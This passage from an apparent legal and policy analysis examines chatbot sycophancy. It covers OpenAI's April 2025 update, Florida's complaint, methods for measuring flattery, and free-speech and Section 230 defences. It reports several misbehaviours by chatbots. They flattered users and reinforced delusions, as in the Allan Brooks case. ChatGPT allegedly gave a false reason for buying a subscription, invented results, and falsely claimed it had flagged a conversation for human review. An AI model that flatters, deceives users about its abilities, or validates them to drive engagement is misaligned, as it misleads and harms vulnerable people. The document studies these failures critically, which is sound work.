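A company's obvious defence is that the flattery was a by-product. It would say that it was trying to make its chatbot more helpful, that each change looked good on its own, and that it acted once it saw the problem. OpenAI said something similar in April 2025, when it wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects".

A company can truthfully say it didn't intend its chatbot to flatter users and still be ordered to stop, because the FTC Act and EU consumer law mostly don't require proof of intent for such an order. Lack of intent is a more useful defense against penalties and under the AI Act. The European Commission accepts that "merely incidental" manipulation is not purposeful, but only if the provider took appropriate measures to prevent and reduce any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A company that trained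 its chatbot on users' approval and never tested it for flattery would find that hard to show.

The guidelines treat hallucinations similarly. False output may fall outside the ban if the company has told users about the limitation, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health. A company that advertises its chatbot for health questions would struggle to meet the last condition.

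Even where the defence works, it explains only how the flattery arose. Suppose the invented company whose update lowered its rate of correcting users' mistakes from 80% to 65% had run the test a month after release instead of before. For that month, it can honestly call the drop an unnoticed by-product. Once it has the results, it has to choose between the two versions, and the defence doesn't explain a decision to keep the new one.

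In Florida, the penalty could depend heavily on that date. Suppose 2,000 Floridians a month subscribe because of an advert promising honest advice, and a court counts each subscription as a separate violation. After the test, the maximum penalty would grow by $20 million for each month the company keeps both the advert and the update. The company might owe no penalty for the month before the test, unless the state shows that it should have tested earlier.

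A company can have decent reasons for keeping a flattering version of its chatbot for a while. The older version may be worse at mathematics, or a rushed fix may produce a chatbot that argues with people who are right. A court should give those reasons some weight, particularly if the company warned its users and was working on a better version. But they are arguments about benefits and remedies, and a company that makes them has conceded that it knew the chatbot was flattering users.

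Penalties based on actual knowledge give companies a reason not to test for flattery, because testing creates evidence against them. A "should have known" standard weakens this incentive, since a regulator can point to tests that other companies run. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, three years before OpenAI's launch. After OpenAI publicly explained what had gone wrong, no other large company could plausibly claim that it didn't know about the risk.

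The next table applies the standards to a company that did not notice its chatbot's flattery, one that noticed it and kept it, and one that sought flattery because it retained customers. The table assumes that the regulator can prove everything else, including any injury or misleading claim that the law requires.

| Law | By-product | Noticed and kept | Sought for retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Order to stop | Order to stop; refunds possible if the conduct was plainly dishonest | The same, with a stronger case for refunds |
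| Florida's consumer law | Order to stop; penalties only if the company should have known | Penalties likely | Penalties very likely |
| Adam's Law | Penalty only if precautions were unreasonable | Probably negligent, perhaps intentional | Intentional |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading claims covered; otherwise depends on the care taken | Hard to claim diligence | Very hard to claim diligence |
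| AI Act | Outside the ban if incidental and the company took precautions | Hard to call incidental without a serious attempt to fix it | Purpose shown |

The table rests on a large assumption. If a company flattered its users on purpose, told them so, and did no measurable harm, the FTC would probably lose, even if the company's emails made its motive look bad.

### What OpenAI's staff knew in April 2025

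Little internal evidence about flattery is public, and most of it concerns this one release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that their newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their accounts are detailed, but a regulator would need the underlying documents or sworn testimony.

By April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for its product team. OpenAI used intelligence and safety tests to narrow down the candidate versions, then tried a handful on some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI doesn't mention daily returns to this version in its own account.

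HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. The team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy, according to three employees, but OpenAI still released HH.

OpenAI's account is different. It says that some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts may be true. Staff could have described the gushing replies one way on Slack and another way when the company was deciding on the launch, or the people who made the decision may never have seen the Slack channel. The dated messages would settle much of this and would also show whether anyone connected the flattery with the rise in users returning each day.

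According to the reporters, OpenAI had a version, HH, that brought people back, and a warning that it validated them too much, and chose it because of its return numbers. If the warning reached the people in charge, the flattery was more than an unnoticed by-product. But nothing the employees described shows that OpenAI chose HH because it flattered people. The company could have believed that users returned because the answers were better, and ignored a tester who thought otherwise.

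OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. This supports the company's claim that it did not want a flattering chatbot, but makes it harder to argue that nobody had thought of the problem. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". These two facts may be more useful for Florida's "should have known" test than the disputed Slack channel, because OpenAI has put both in writing.

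The choice of training signal is weaker evidence of intent. A reward for thumbs-up clicks shows only that the company wanted to please users. A reward for longer conversations would be more suspicious, since a good answer can end a conversation. OpenAI has not said that it used such a reward.

OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call", but it was judging the decision with hindsight, so the phrase does not establish what anyone believed on 24 April. American courts generally refuse to treat a later fix as proof of fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The rollback may therefore be of little use to a plaintiff, although the written explanation might still be admissible.

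The rollback is, if anything, more awkward for OpenAI than the release. The company went back to a version from late March, known as GG. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not want to go back further, because GG had improved ChatGPT's mathematics, science and coding. This is a better example of a company noticing flattery and keeping it than the return of GPT-4o that August, because Altman, the chief executive, had himself named the fault.

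OpenAI can fairly answer that GG was the less flattering of the two versions, and it described GG at the time as having "more balanced responses". It had also said it was changing its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In August it made GPT-5, which validated users less, the default model. A court would have to decide whether four months was a reasonable time to leave hundreds of millions of people using a model with a known problem, and what OpenAI should have told them in the meantime.

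OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is a sensible reason, but it would be more convincing with evidence that the company also checked whether people were returning for flattery. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The memo came too late to explain the April release, but it could matter in a case about a later model if other documents showed that staff had tried to meet the target by making the chatbot more agreeable.

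### What Florida infers

Florida's complaint alleges much more than this evidence shows. It says OpenAI designed sycophancy as a "feature" to draw users into deeper conversations, regardless of truth or safety, because longer use allegedly brings in training data and subscriptions. OpenAI has said publicly that the flattery was a mistake it failed to catch.

The Florida Attorney General supports the allegation mainly with what ChatGPT wrote. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence even of flattery, because yes may be the right answer to many of the questions people ask. The case of Allan Brooks, a user who came to believe that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, is stronger evidence. According to the complaint, a former OpenAI safety researcher found that ChatGPT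 had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot told him he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory further, and he bought one.

If that is accurate, it links flattery to a payment, which most research on flattery does not. It still doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI planned the link. A model trained to be encouraging and able to describe the company's paid plans could produce the same conversation by accident.

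The complaint also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for the original GPT-4o to one week in 2024, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. This would be evidence of carelessness about safety in general, but it concerns a launch a year before the April update and does not show what anyone knew about flattery.

The paragraphs of Florida's complaint that call the flattery purposeful do not mention the test that HH won, though it would be better evidence than chat logs. Florida alleges a deliberate scheme but may not need to prove one, since its penalties require only that OpenAI should have known. The test results may still become public, because 42 state attorneys general have demanded OpenAI's documents on sycophancy and user retention.

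## How could a regulator measure flattery and prove that it caused injury?

Internal documents can show what a company knew, but they rarely show how often its chatbot flatters people or how much worse off those people are. A regulator can now estimate how often a chatbot flatters fairly well. Estimating the harm is much harder, because it depends on what would have happened to the same people with a less flattering chatbot, and companies hold most of the data needed to work that out.

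### Three ways to measure flattery

The simplest test is to ask a chatbot questions with known answers, reply "Are you sure?" after each correct answer, and count how often the model switches to a wrong one. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that this doesn't separate flattery from a general lack of robustness. An unstable model might change its answer whenever it gets the same question twice. To control for this, the tester could also repeat the question without challenging the answer. If a model changes 25% of its correct answers to wrong ones when challenged and 10% when the tester only repeats the question, only the difference of 15 percentage points is plausibly due to the pressure.

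The tester also has to check whether the user was right. Tech Policy Press describes a study that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of chatbot interactions. But the study also examined cases in which the user was correct and the chatbot should have agreed, so a regulator couldn't quote 58% as a rate of harmful flattery.

A second method compares the chatbot's verdicts with those of human judges, as Cheng and colleagues did with Reddit quarrels. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* describes a similar test of 4,000 posts, in which chatbots sided with 42% of the writers whom people had blamed. The figure in Cheng and colleagues' study was 51%, so the result evidently depends on the posts and models chosen. The Star's *Research confirms AI is a 'yes-man in your pocket'* (2025) reports that telling the models to give direct advice, even if critical, improved their negative assessments by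 only 3 percentage points. Instructions made a far larger difference in Naveed and Fain's tests on factual questions, so a company can't prove that an instruction fixes both kinds of flattery by testing it on only one.

Raters can also score transcripts of real conversations. Anthropic's automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. This method has the advantage of measuring actual use. However, one of Anthropic's criteria was whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and a good adviser should sometimes change position.

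The reliability of these rates depends on the rater. In Moore and colleagues' study of chat logs, agreement between the AI rater and the human majority was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the human raters was 0.61. For one category, whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the AI's agreement with people was 0.08. When two of the researchers reread all 133 messages that the AI had labelled as expressing violent thoughts, they upheld the label for 82.

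Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader did better, matching the majority human judgment on 92% of 299 replies. It uses notes on whether each of the user's claims is valid. An investigator could prepare such notes for a set of test questions, but could hardly do so for millions of private conversations.

Batzner and colleagues mainly object that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive flattering replies. They suggest that researchers who don't measure this should use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias". The studies they compared date from 2022 to 2024, and later experiments have asked users about their perceptions. How much this gap matters to a regulator depends on the legal claim. A deception claim depends on what customers understood, so the regulator needs evidence from customers. A regulator trying to prove injury could miss the worst cases by asking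 people whether they felt flattered, because many users mistake flattering advice for objective advice.

### Long conversations

Most of these tests use a single question or a few turns, while the most serious reported harms come from conversations that lasted for weeks. A short test can overstate or understate the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put 32,000 tokens of conversation, roughly the length of a short book, between a user's profile and the question. Without that conversation, the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. It added 3.9 points after a long conversation about mathematics and science, and 1.8 points after one that already reflected the user's character. A test with only a profile and a question would therefore overstate the profile's effect later in a long conversation.

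The researchers wrote those conversations in advance, so the test could not capture a chatbot building on its own earlier flattery. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found signs of a similar effect in the chat logs of 19 people who had become deluded while using chatbots. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how strongly earlier messages predicted later ones. A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first, but after about two turns it was larger than the user's effect on the chatbot. Added up over time, the chatbot's earlier messages had the most influence on its own later ones.

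A test of 20 separate questions would miss flattery that develops over a long conversation. A regulator could have another model play a user who becomes steadily more convinced of an idea, and report how the chatbot's replies change over several hundred turns. The simulated user would be cruder than a real one, but the regulator would use the same simulation to test every company's chatbot.

### What an excess of 20 points proves

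Suppose a regulator gives a chatbot 1,000 accounts of disputes. Human judges side with the writer in 40% of them and the chatbot does so in 60%, an excess of 20 percentage points. Treating the two sets of verdicts as independent samples, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4.3 points. The true excess on disputes like these probably lies between 16 and 24 points. Both sets of verdicts concern the same disputes, so the margin would be narrower if the chatbot and the judges tended to agree on which writers deserved support. If the chatbot backed everyone the judges backed, plus another 200 writers, it would shrink to about 2.5 points.

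The test would prove that this chatbot tends to side with users more often than these judges do, since chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. But the margin of error accounts only for chance, not for grading mistakes. If an AI grader mistook one in ten unsupportive replies for supportive ones, a chatbot that sided with users 55.6% of the time would score 60%, and the grader's mistakes would account for more than four points of the gap between the chatbot and the judges.

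The result also doesn't prove that the human rate is right. Reddit voters are strangers who have heard one side of a quarrel, and they may be harsher than a good friend or a counsellor. If a panel of family mediators sided with the writer in 55% of the same disputes, the excess would fall to five points. The regulator could reduce this problem by using cases with better evidence about who was right. It could also test for consistency, as in the example of the two sisters, which can be done without knowing who was right.

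The excess does not show that anyone was hurt either, since some users will ignore the advice and others would have done the same thing without it. It also does not show whether the company wanted the result.

### Injury to the public and injury to one person

To stop a practice, a regulator usually has to show that it is likely to injure people in general, while someone suing for damages has to show that it injured them. Evidence that proves one may not prove the other.

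Suppose 100 per million users of a plain chatbot develop a serious delusion within a year, compared with 150 per million users of a flattering one, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Flattery then causes 50 extra cases per million, which is strong evidence for a regulator. But nobody can tell which of the 150 people would have become ill anyway, so on these figures alone, the chance that flattery caused any particular person's delusion is 50 ÷ 150, or one in three. That is below the usual civil standard of "more likely than not", which would be met only if more than 200 per million users of the flattering chatbot developed delusions. A plaintiff could still win with more specific evidence, such as a chat log in which the user gives up a false belief and the chatbot talks them back into it.

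The FTC needs only the first kind of proof, because its unfairness test covers likely injury. Randomised experiments such as Cheng and colleagues' provide that proof for people's attitudes after a quarrel, but there is nothing comparable for delusions. According to an article from Santa Clara University, OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Even a small effect would matter at that scale, but the estimate isn't evidence of one, because some people in any population that large will be psychotic or manic. Georgetown Law notes that OpenAI has not described its method in detail and warns that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. A fall in the rate could therefore reflect a safer chatbot or just a different way of counting.

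Since an experiment on delusions would be unethical, Mehta and colleagues relied on the timing of messages. Their model predicted users' delusional messages significantly better when it included the chatbot's earlier messages. This is better evidence of causation than a simple correlation, but something else, such as several nights without sleep, could affect both sides of the conversation. They also measured endorsement of delusions, which is narrower than flattery, and all 19 people they studied had already come to harm.

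### The case of Allan Brooks

The best-documented individual case is Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, who asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May 2025. According to Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), the chatbot told him within 36 messages that he had "pierced the veil". Over the next three weeks he came to believe that he had invented a new kind of mathematics and used it to break the world's encryption, and he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Brooks had no history of mental illness, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

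The Florida Attorney General's complaint takes its rates of 91% for flattery and 86% for agreement from Milton's magazine article, but both originate in an analysis by the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, which supports a narrower claim. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, the rates come from one sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed "the user's uniqueness", which the complaint calls flattery. Futurism reported that Adler used classifiers OpenAI had developed in research with MIT, so he did not design the measures to suit his argument.

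With 200 randomly chosen messages, the margin of error would be four or five points, so the rates are high even allowing for error. But there is nothing to compare them with, because nobody has published the same classifiers' rates for conversations with thousands of ordinary ChatGPT users, or for the same conversation with a less flattering model. Brooks's 91% would be weak evidence that flattery caused harm if an ordinary chat about gardening scored 80%, and much stronger evidence if it scored 20%.

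The dates also complicate the case. OpenAI had finished withdrawing its April update about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so that version cannot have started his delusion. A plaintiff would have to blame the version that replaced it, which Altman also criticized publicly, or some other feature. Milton points to an expansion of ChatGPT's memory that April. In his lawsuit, Brooks blames a series of design updates between 2023 and May 2025, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*.

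Flattery was also only part of what the chatbot did. Brooks supplied the first loose idea, but the chatbot suggested applying it to cryptography, claimed that the code they had written together worked, and told him to alert the authorities. The invented test results might have persuaded him even if the chatbot had reported them dryly, but he might have dismissed them sooner if it had not spent days telling him he was a genius. A court can treat flattery as one cause among several, but a regulator would have to show that reducing the flattery would have prevented or lessened the injury.

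**The paid upgrade** is the easiest injury to identify. Milton writes that two days into the conversation, the chatbot told Brooks he needed a paid plan for the computing power to continue, and he bought one for $275 a year. Takeuchi, summarising a New York Times report, says that Brooks had reached the limits of the free version and upgraded for $20 a month. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different cases. If the chatbot gave a false reason for paying, it was a fairly ordinary deception about a product. If Brooks simply ran out of free messages, the regulator would have to argue that flattery prolonged the conversation until he reached the limit.

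A later false statement may be even easier to prove. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report itself, it told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces an extract in which Adler explains that ChatGPT had no ability to do so. A regulator could object to this false statement about OpenAI's service, made to a distressed customer, without relying on a theory of flattery.

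**Brooks's own conduct** could support either side. When his brother told him to snap out of it, he played the theory down in front of his brother and carried on. When he first consulted Google's Gemini, he asked leading questions, and it answered that the theory, if viable, would make him one of the greatest minds in history. OpenAI could say that he ignored a warning and sought out praise. But he also asked ChatGPT whether he was deluded, more often than most customers would check a product's reliability, and it kept telling him that he wasn't. The four friends he consulted were enthusiastic too, so his mistake was not especially unusual.

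Brooks asked Gemini again on 24 May, using a more neutral, hypothetical question. This time it put the odds that he had made such a discovery at close to zero, and after he spent half an hour relaying messages between the two chatbots, his delusion collapsed. This is the closest available substitute for the missing comparison. It suggests that a frank answer could have changed his mind, although by then dozens of experts had failed to reply to him and he already had serious doubts. It doesn't show that Gemini was the less flattering product, since Gemini had encouraged him when he asked differently. He may also be atypical, because Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting people's delusions is often ineffective.

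An expert could get closer by rerunning the conversation. OpenAI could load everything up to message 36 into a less flattering version of the model and see how it replied, then repeat the test at messages 500 and 5,000. If the less flattering version replied on the first evening that the idea was not mathematics, that would be good evidence that a better product was possible. But Brooks would then have written something different, so a replay can show only the chatbot's next reply, not what he would have believed three weeks later.

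ChatGPT's conduct as a whole seems more likely than not to have prolonged Brooks's delusion. The evidence that flattery in particular caused it is weaker, though still substantial. Florida can't count his losses as injuries to Floridians because he lives in Canada, so his case is useful to the state mainly as an example of what the product could do.

### What is the injury worth?

Brooks's subscription was probably his smallest loss. If 300 hours of his time were worth $20 an hour, he lost $6,000, more than 20 times the price of the plan. That estimate may be too high, because he might have enjoyed some of those hours anyway, or too low, because it leaves out any effect on his work. He also used a week of holiday, neglected his children and embarrassed himself in front of people in the field whom he had hoped to impress. A court hearing a private lawsuit can put a dollar value on distress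 and lost reputation. The FTC normally doesn't count emotional harm, so it would have to base its case on the money and perhaps the time.

Most bad advice has less dramatic results. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse* describes Amanda, who was dating a man who had said he couldn't be serious. For four months she asked ChatGPT why he acted as if he were serious, and it told her that he was probably hiding serious feelings. Then he disappeared. She lost time and perhaps the chance to meet someone else, but no money, and the man's behaviour had misled her too. Such losses could add up to more than the harm from all the delusions, but no regulator has an accepted way to put a monetary value on them.

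For decisions about money, a regulator can compare outcomes under two versions of a chatbot and count only the difference. It still needs to know how many people act on what they are told. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, offers some evidence. It found that assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, such as romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and that users appeared to follow these scripts word for word. It is hard to confirm that they did, because a chat log usually ends before the user acts.

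The benefits are just as hard to value. The subscriber protests that brought GPT-4o back in August 2025 are evidence of a benefit, because people rarely complain about losing something they don't value. The model's 0.1% share of daily users before its final retirement understates its appeal, because free users couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

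The protests are weaker evidence that people valued the flattery, since subscribers had asked for the model's warmth. Someone dependent on the model would have protested at least as loudly as someone who simply liked it. The protesters' distress also counts as a harm of the remedy. If a regulator makes a company change a chatbot's manner overnight, some users will feel that they have lost a friend, so phasing in the change may be better.

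A rough calculation shows that the result of the test can depend on how a regulator counts these benefits. In the invented case from the analysis of US law, a less accurate update cost the subscribers who followed its bad advice $300,000 a month. If each of the 10 million subscribers would pay 50 cents a month more for the new version's pleasant manner, the benefit would be $5 million a month, and the update would pass easily. But the regulator should count only the benefit that a warm, accurate chatbot couldn't also provide. If such a chatbot would give subscribers 48 of the 50 cents, the remaining benefit is $200,000 a month, which is less than the injury. Subscribers might also offer less than 50 cents if they knew the pleasant version gave them worse advice, so a survey should tell them about its accuracy before asking what they would pay.

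### Records and experiments that would help

Companies may already have the data for this comparison. They normally assign people at random in an A/B test, so testing a more flattering version is an experiment on flattery, even if the company ran it for another reason. OpenAI ran such a test before the April 2025 release. A regulator could ask how the two groups later compared in hours of use, subscription purchases, refund requests, and conversations flagged by safety classifiers.

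The test's ability to detect harm would depend on its size. Suppose 0.07% of users on the old version showed signs of psychosis or mania, and flattery in the new version raised that share by a tenth. With 5 million people in each group, there would be about 3,500 cases on the old version and 3,850 on the new one. That difference of 350 is well outside the margin of error of about 170. With 100,000 people in each group, there would be about 70 cases and 77, a difference that chance could easily produce. OpenAI has said only that a small share of users took part, and the test may have been too short to reveal harms that develop slowly.

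In a new experiment, a company could give randomly chosen users a less flattering chatbot than the one it already sells and follow both groups for six months. This would avoid the ethical objection to deliberately making people deluded, although the company would have to watch for people who did worse without the encouragement.

| What the regulator needs to know | Record or experiment | Who holds it or could run it |
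|---|---|---|
| Did flattery increase use or payment? | A/B test results linked to later use, upgrades and cancellations | The company |
| How would a plainer version have replied? | Old models, system prompts and stored memories, for replays | The company |
| Is a high flattery score unusual? | The same classifiers run on a random sample of all conversations | The company, or researchers it gives access to |
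| Did people act on the advice? | Follow-up interviews, bank records, chat logs users export | Users |
| Did serious illness become more common? | Medical records linked to chatbot use, with consent | Hospitals and insurers, with the company |

Moore and colleagues had to find cases through a support group and public appeals. They recommend that companies share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories, including borderline cases in which nobody reported an injury. These cases would be especially useful because they could show why some people who receive a lot of flattery come to no harm. Voluntary publication is a poor substitute because, as Adler warns in a quote in the Santa Clara article, companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

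A regulator that opens an investigation should first order the company to keep every model version it released or tested. The company can reconstruct a spreadsheet later, but nobody can replay a conversation on a deleted model.

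## Do free-speech protection and platform immunity stand in the way?

A regulator that can measure flattery and prove injury may still lose in an American court, because the First Amendment prevents the government from restricting most speech. Flattery is speech, so a company can describe almost any order against it as censorship. That defence is strong when a regulator tries to dictate what a chatbot tells people, but weak when the company advertised honest advice it didn't provide. Companies may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, but it probably doesn't protect text that a company's own model writes.

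### Whose speech is it?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so any protection has to come from the rights of the company or its users.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that developers express themselves when they choose what a model learns from, what it is optimised for and how it should behave. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression. The comparison suits a company that has written a detailed account of the character it wants its chatbot to have, but it is weak for accidental flattery. A company could hardly defend flattery in court as an editorial choice after telling a consumer regulator that it was an unintended by-product. That defence would be especially awkward for OpenAI, whose published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy.

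Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in *Moody* that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. Training a chatbot on thumbs-up clicks is fairly similar, though the company still decides how much weight to give the clicks.

Users' rights are a firmer basis for the defence. The three groups point out that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, including information the government considers false. Someone who wants a chatbot to praise her poems has an interest in reading the praise even if nobody at the company meant to provide it.

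### The *Garcia* ruling

Courts have barely tested these arguments on chatbots. The main ruling came in a case that Tech Justice Law Project's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Seltzer III, died by suicide. He had been talking to characters on the companion app Character.AI.

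The company asked the court to dismiss every claim on free-speech grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that the company argued that courts had consistently rejected negligence and product-liability claims over harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that an order changing how its characters interact would violate users' right to receive speech.

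Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds in May 2025. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters with video games and social media without explaining how the characters express ideas in the same way. Conway thought the output looked more like the kind of algorithm Justice Barrett had doubts about.

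She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in it. Her examples of design included missing age checks and characters programmed with human mannerisms. The mannerisms matter most for flattery because she counted them as design even though they are a way of talking. Garcia's claim under Florida's consumer-protection law also survived, and Florida is now using the same statute against OpenAI.

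Conway held only that the company had not yet shown that chatbot output is protected speech, not that it is unprotected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she was wrong. The case then ended in a confidential settlement, so no appeals court ruled on the question, and other judges are free to disagree with her.

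The critics are probably right on their main point, that a chatbot's replies are speech. People read the replies for what they mean, and it is hard to see why they should lose the right to read them because a model chose the words. A regulator would be unwise to build a case on the assumption that the replies are not speech.

Rulings in 2026 have not settled the question. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg decided only that a suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide could proceed without waiting for a similar case in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The suit alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate users, The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University,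 a victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment cannot shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling on that argument could be more useful, although her case is about alleged help with planning an attack, not flattery.

### Content, viewpoint and scrutiny

If a chatbot's replies are protected speech, how strictly a court reviews a rule restricting them depends on the kind of rule. A rule that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which few rules survive. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is narrowly tailored to it. Courts are more lenient with rules that apply whatever the speech is about, and strictest with rules that favour one viewpoint over another.

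Suppose a regulator orders the invented company from earlier sections to make its chatbot go back to correcting users' mistakes 80% of the time. To check compliance, an official would have to read the replies and decide whether each user was mistaken. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that this makes any accuracy standard content-based. That goes slightly too far, because the Supreme Court held in a 2022 case about billboards that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read the sign. But this official would also have to judge whether the chatbot's opinion was right, which makes strict scrutiny likely.

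It is less clear whether the order favours a viewpoint. It would treat a conservative's mistakes and a liberal's the same way, but it would penalise "yes" and allow "no" in answer to the same question. A company could cite a 2020 decision in which the federal appeals court that covers Florida blocked local bans on talk therapy meant to change a child's sexual orientation. The court treated the bans as restrictions on speech even though they applied to licensed professionals giving advice.

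A consistency rule, as in the example of the two sisters, would avoid part of this problem because the regulator would never have to decide who is right. A court might still call the rule content-based, but would find it much harder to call the rule an official view about quarrels.

Strict scrutiny also raises the standard of evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state's studies showed that the games were correlated with aggression but not that they caused it, and the effects were small. California's new clause on excessive praise could face the same problem, because the main experiments on flattery involved adults and found only small effects on reliance after three weeks.

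**Misleading commercial speech** has no First Amendment protection, so the regulator's safest case is against the company's claims about its product. If the company advertises "honest advice you can rely on" while its tests show the advice getting worse, a court can stop the advert without deciding whether the chatbot's replies are speech. The same reasoning probably covers a chatbot that gives a false reason for buying a paid plan, as ChatGPT allegedly did to Allan Brooks. Payment alone doesn't make ordinary advice commercial speech, just as it doesn't make a book commercial speech.

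The government can also make companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A statement such as "Sided with mistaken users in 35% of test cases" might qualify. A warning that "This chatbot flatters you" is riskier, because it would force the company to criticise itself in terms it may dispute. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF have doubts about compulsory benchmark scores for now, but think they could help substantiate claims companies already make. They are more optimistic about requiring companies to publish system prompts, which already exist and so require no new speech. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Publication would expose an instruction to be agreeable, but not flattery that a model had learned from ratings.

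### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot's own words?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not Facebook. In October 2025, for example, a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against Snap over messages a man had sent to a child he later assaulted, according to Mealey's *Delaware Judge Tosses Suit Against Snap, Verizon, Apple* (2025). The protection does not apply if the service is even partly responsible for creating the content.

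A chatbot company could argue that its model only recombines text other people wrote, in response to the user's prompt. This argument has some force when a chatbot repeats a false claim from a web page, but very little when the chatbot flatters someone. ChatGPT, not a third party, wrote to Brooks that he had "pierced the veil", and its tendency to write such things came largely from OpenAI's training.

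The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google for defamation, alleging that its AI tools invented sexual-assault accusations and a criminal record for him. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, let the suit proceed in July. Google had tried to end it by arguing that Starbuck failed to show who received the statements, what damage they did, or that Google knew they were false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Google chose not to rely on Section 230, so Adams did not have to decide whether it applies.

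The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026) that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. The newsletter theinnovationattorney more cautiously notes that courts have not answered the question. That caution is justified, but the little existing case law also points against immunity. In *Bouck*, a case about social media advertising, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) warns that the decision came at an early stage and does not bind other courts.

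Section 230 immunity is also hard to combine with the First Amendment defence. To claim immunity, a company has to argue that the words came from someone else, but its strongest claim to be a protected speaker is that they express its own choices. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's video recommendations were its own speech and therefore outside Section 230. A chatbot company could avoid the contradiction by basing its First Amendment defence only on its users' right to receive the replies.

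### Where design ends and speech begins

Social media cases show that judges can rule separately on each feature of a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California did this with features alleged to make young people addicted to Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. She allowed claims about poor parental controls and the lack of tools for limiting one's own use. She held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds, and that the First Amendment barred a claim about the timing of notifications the companies had written themselves.

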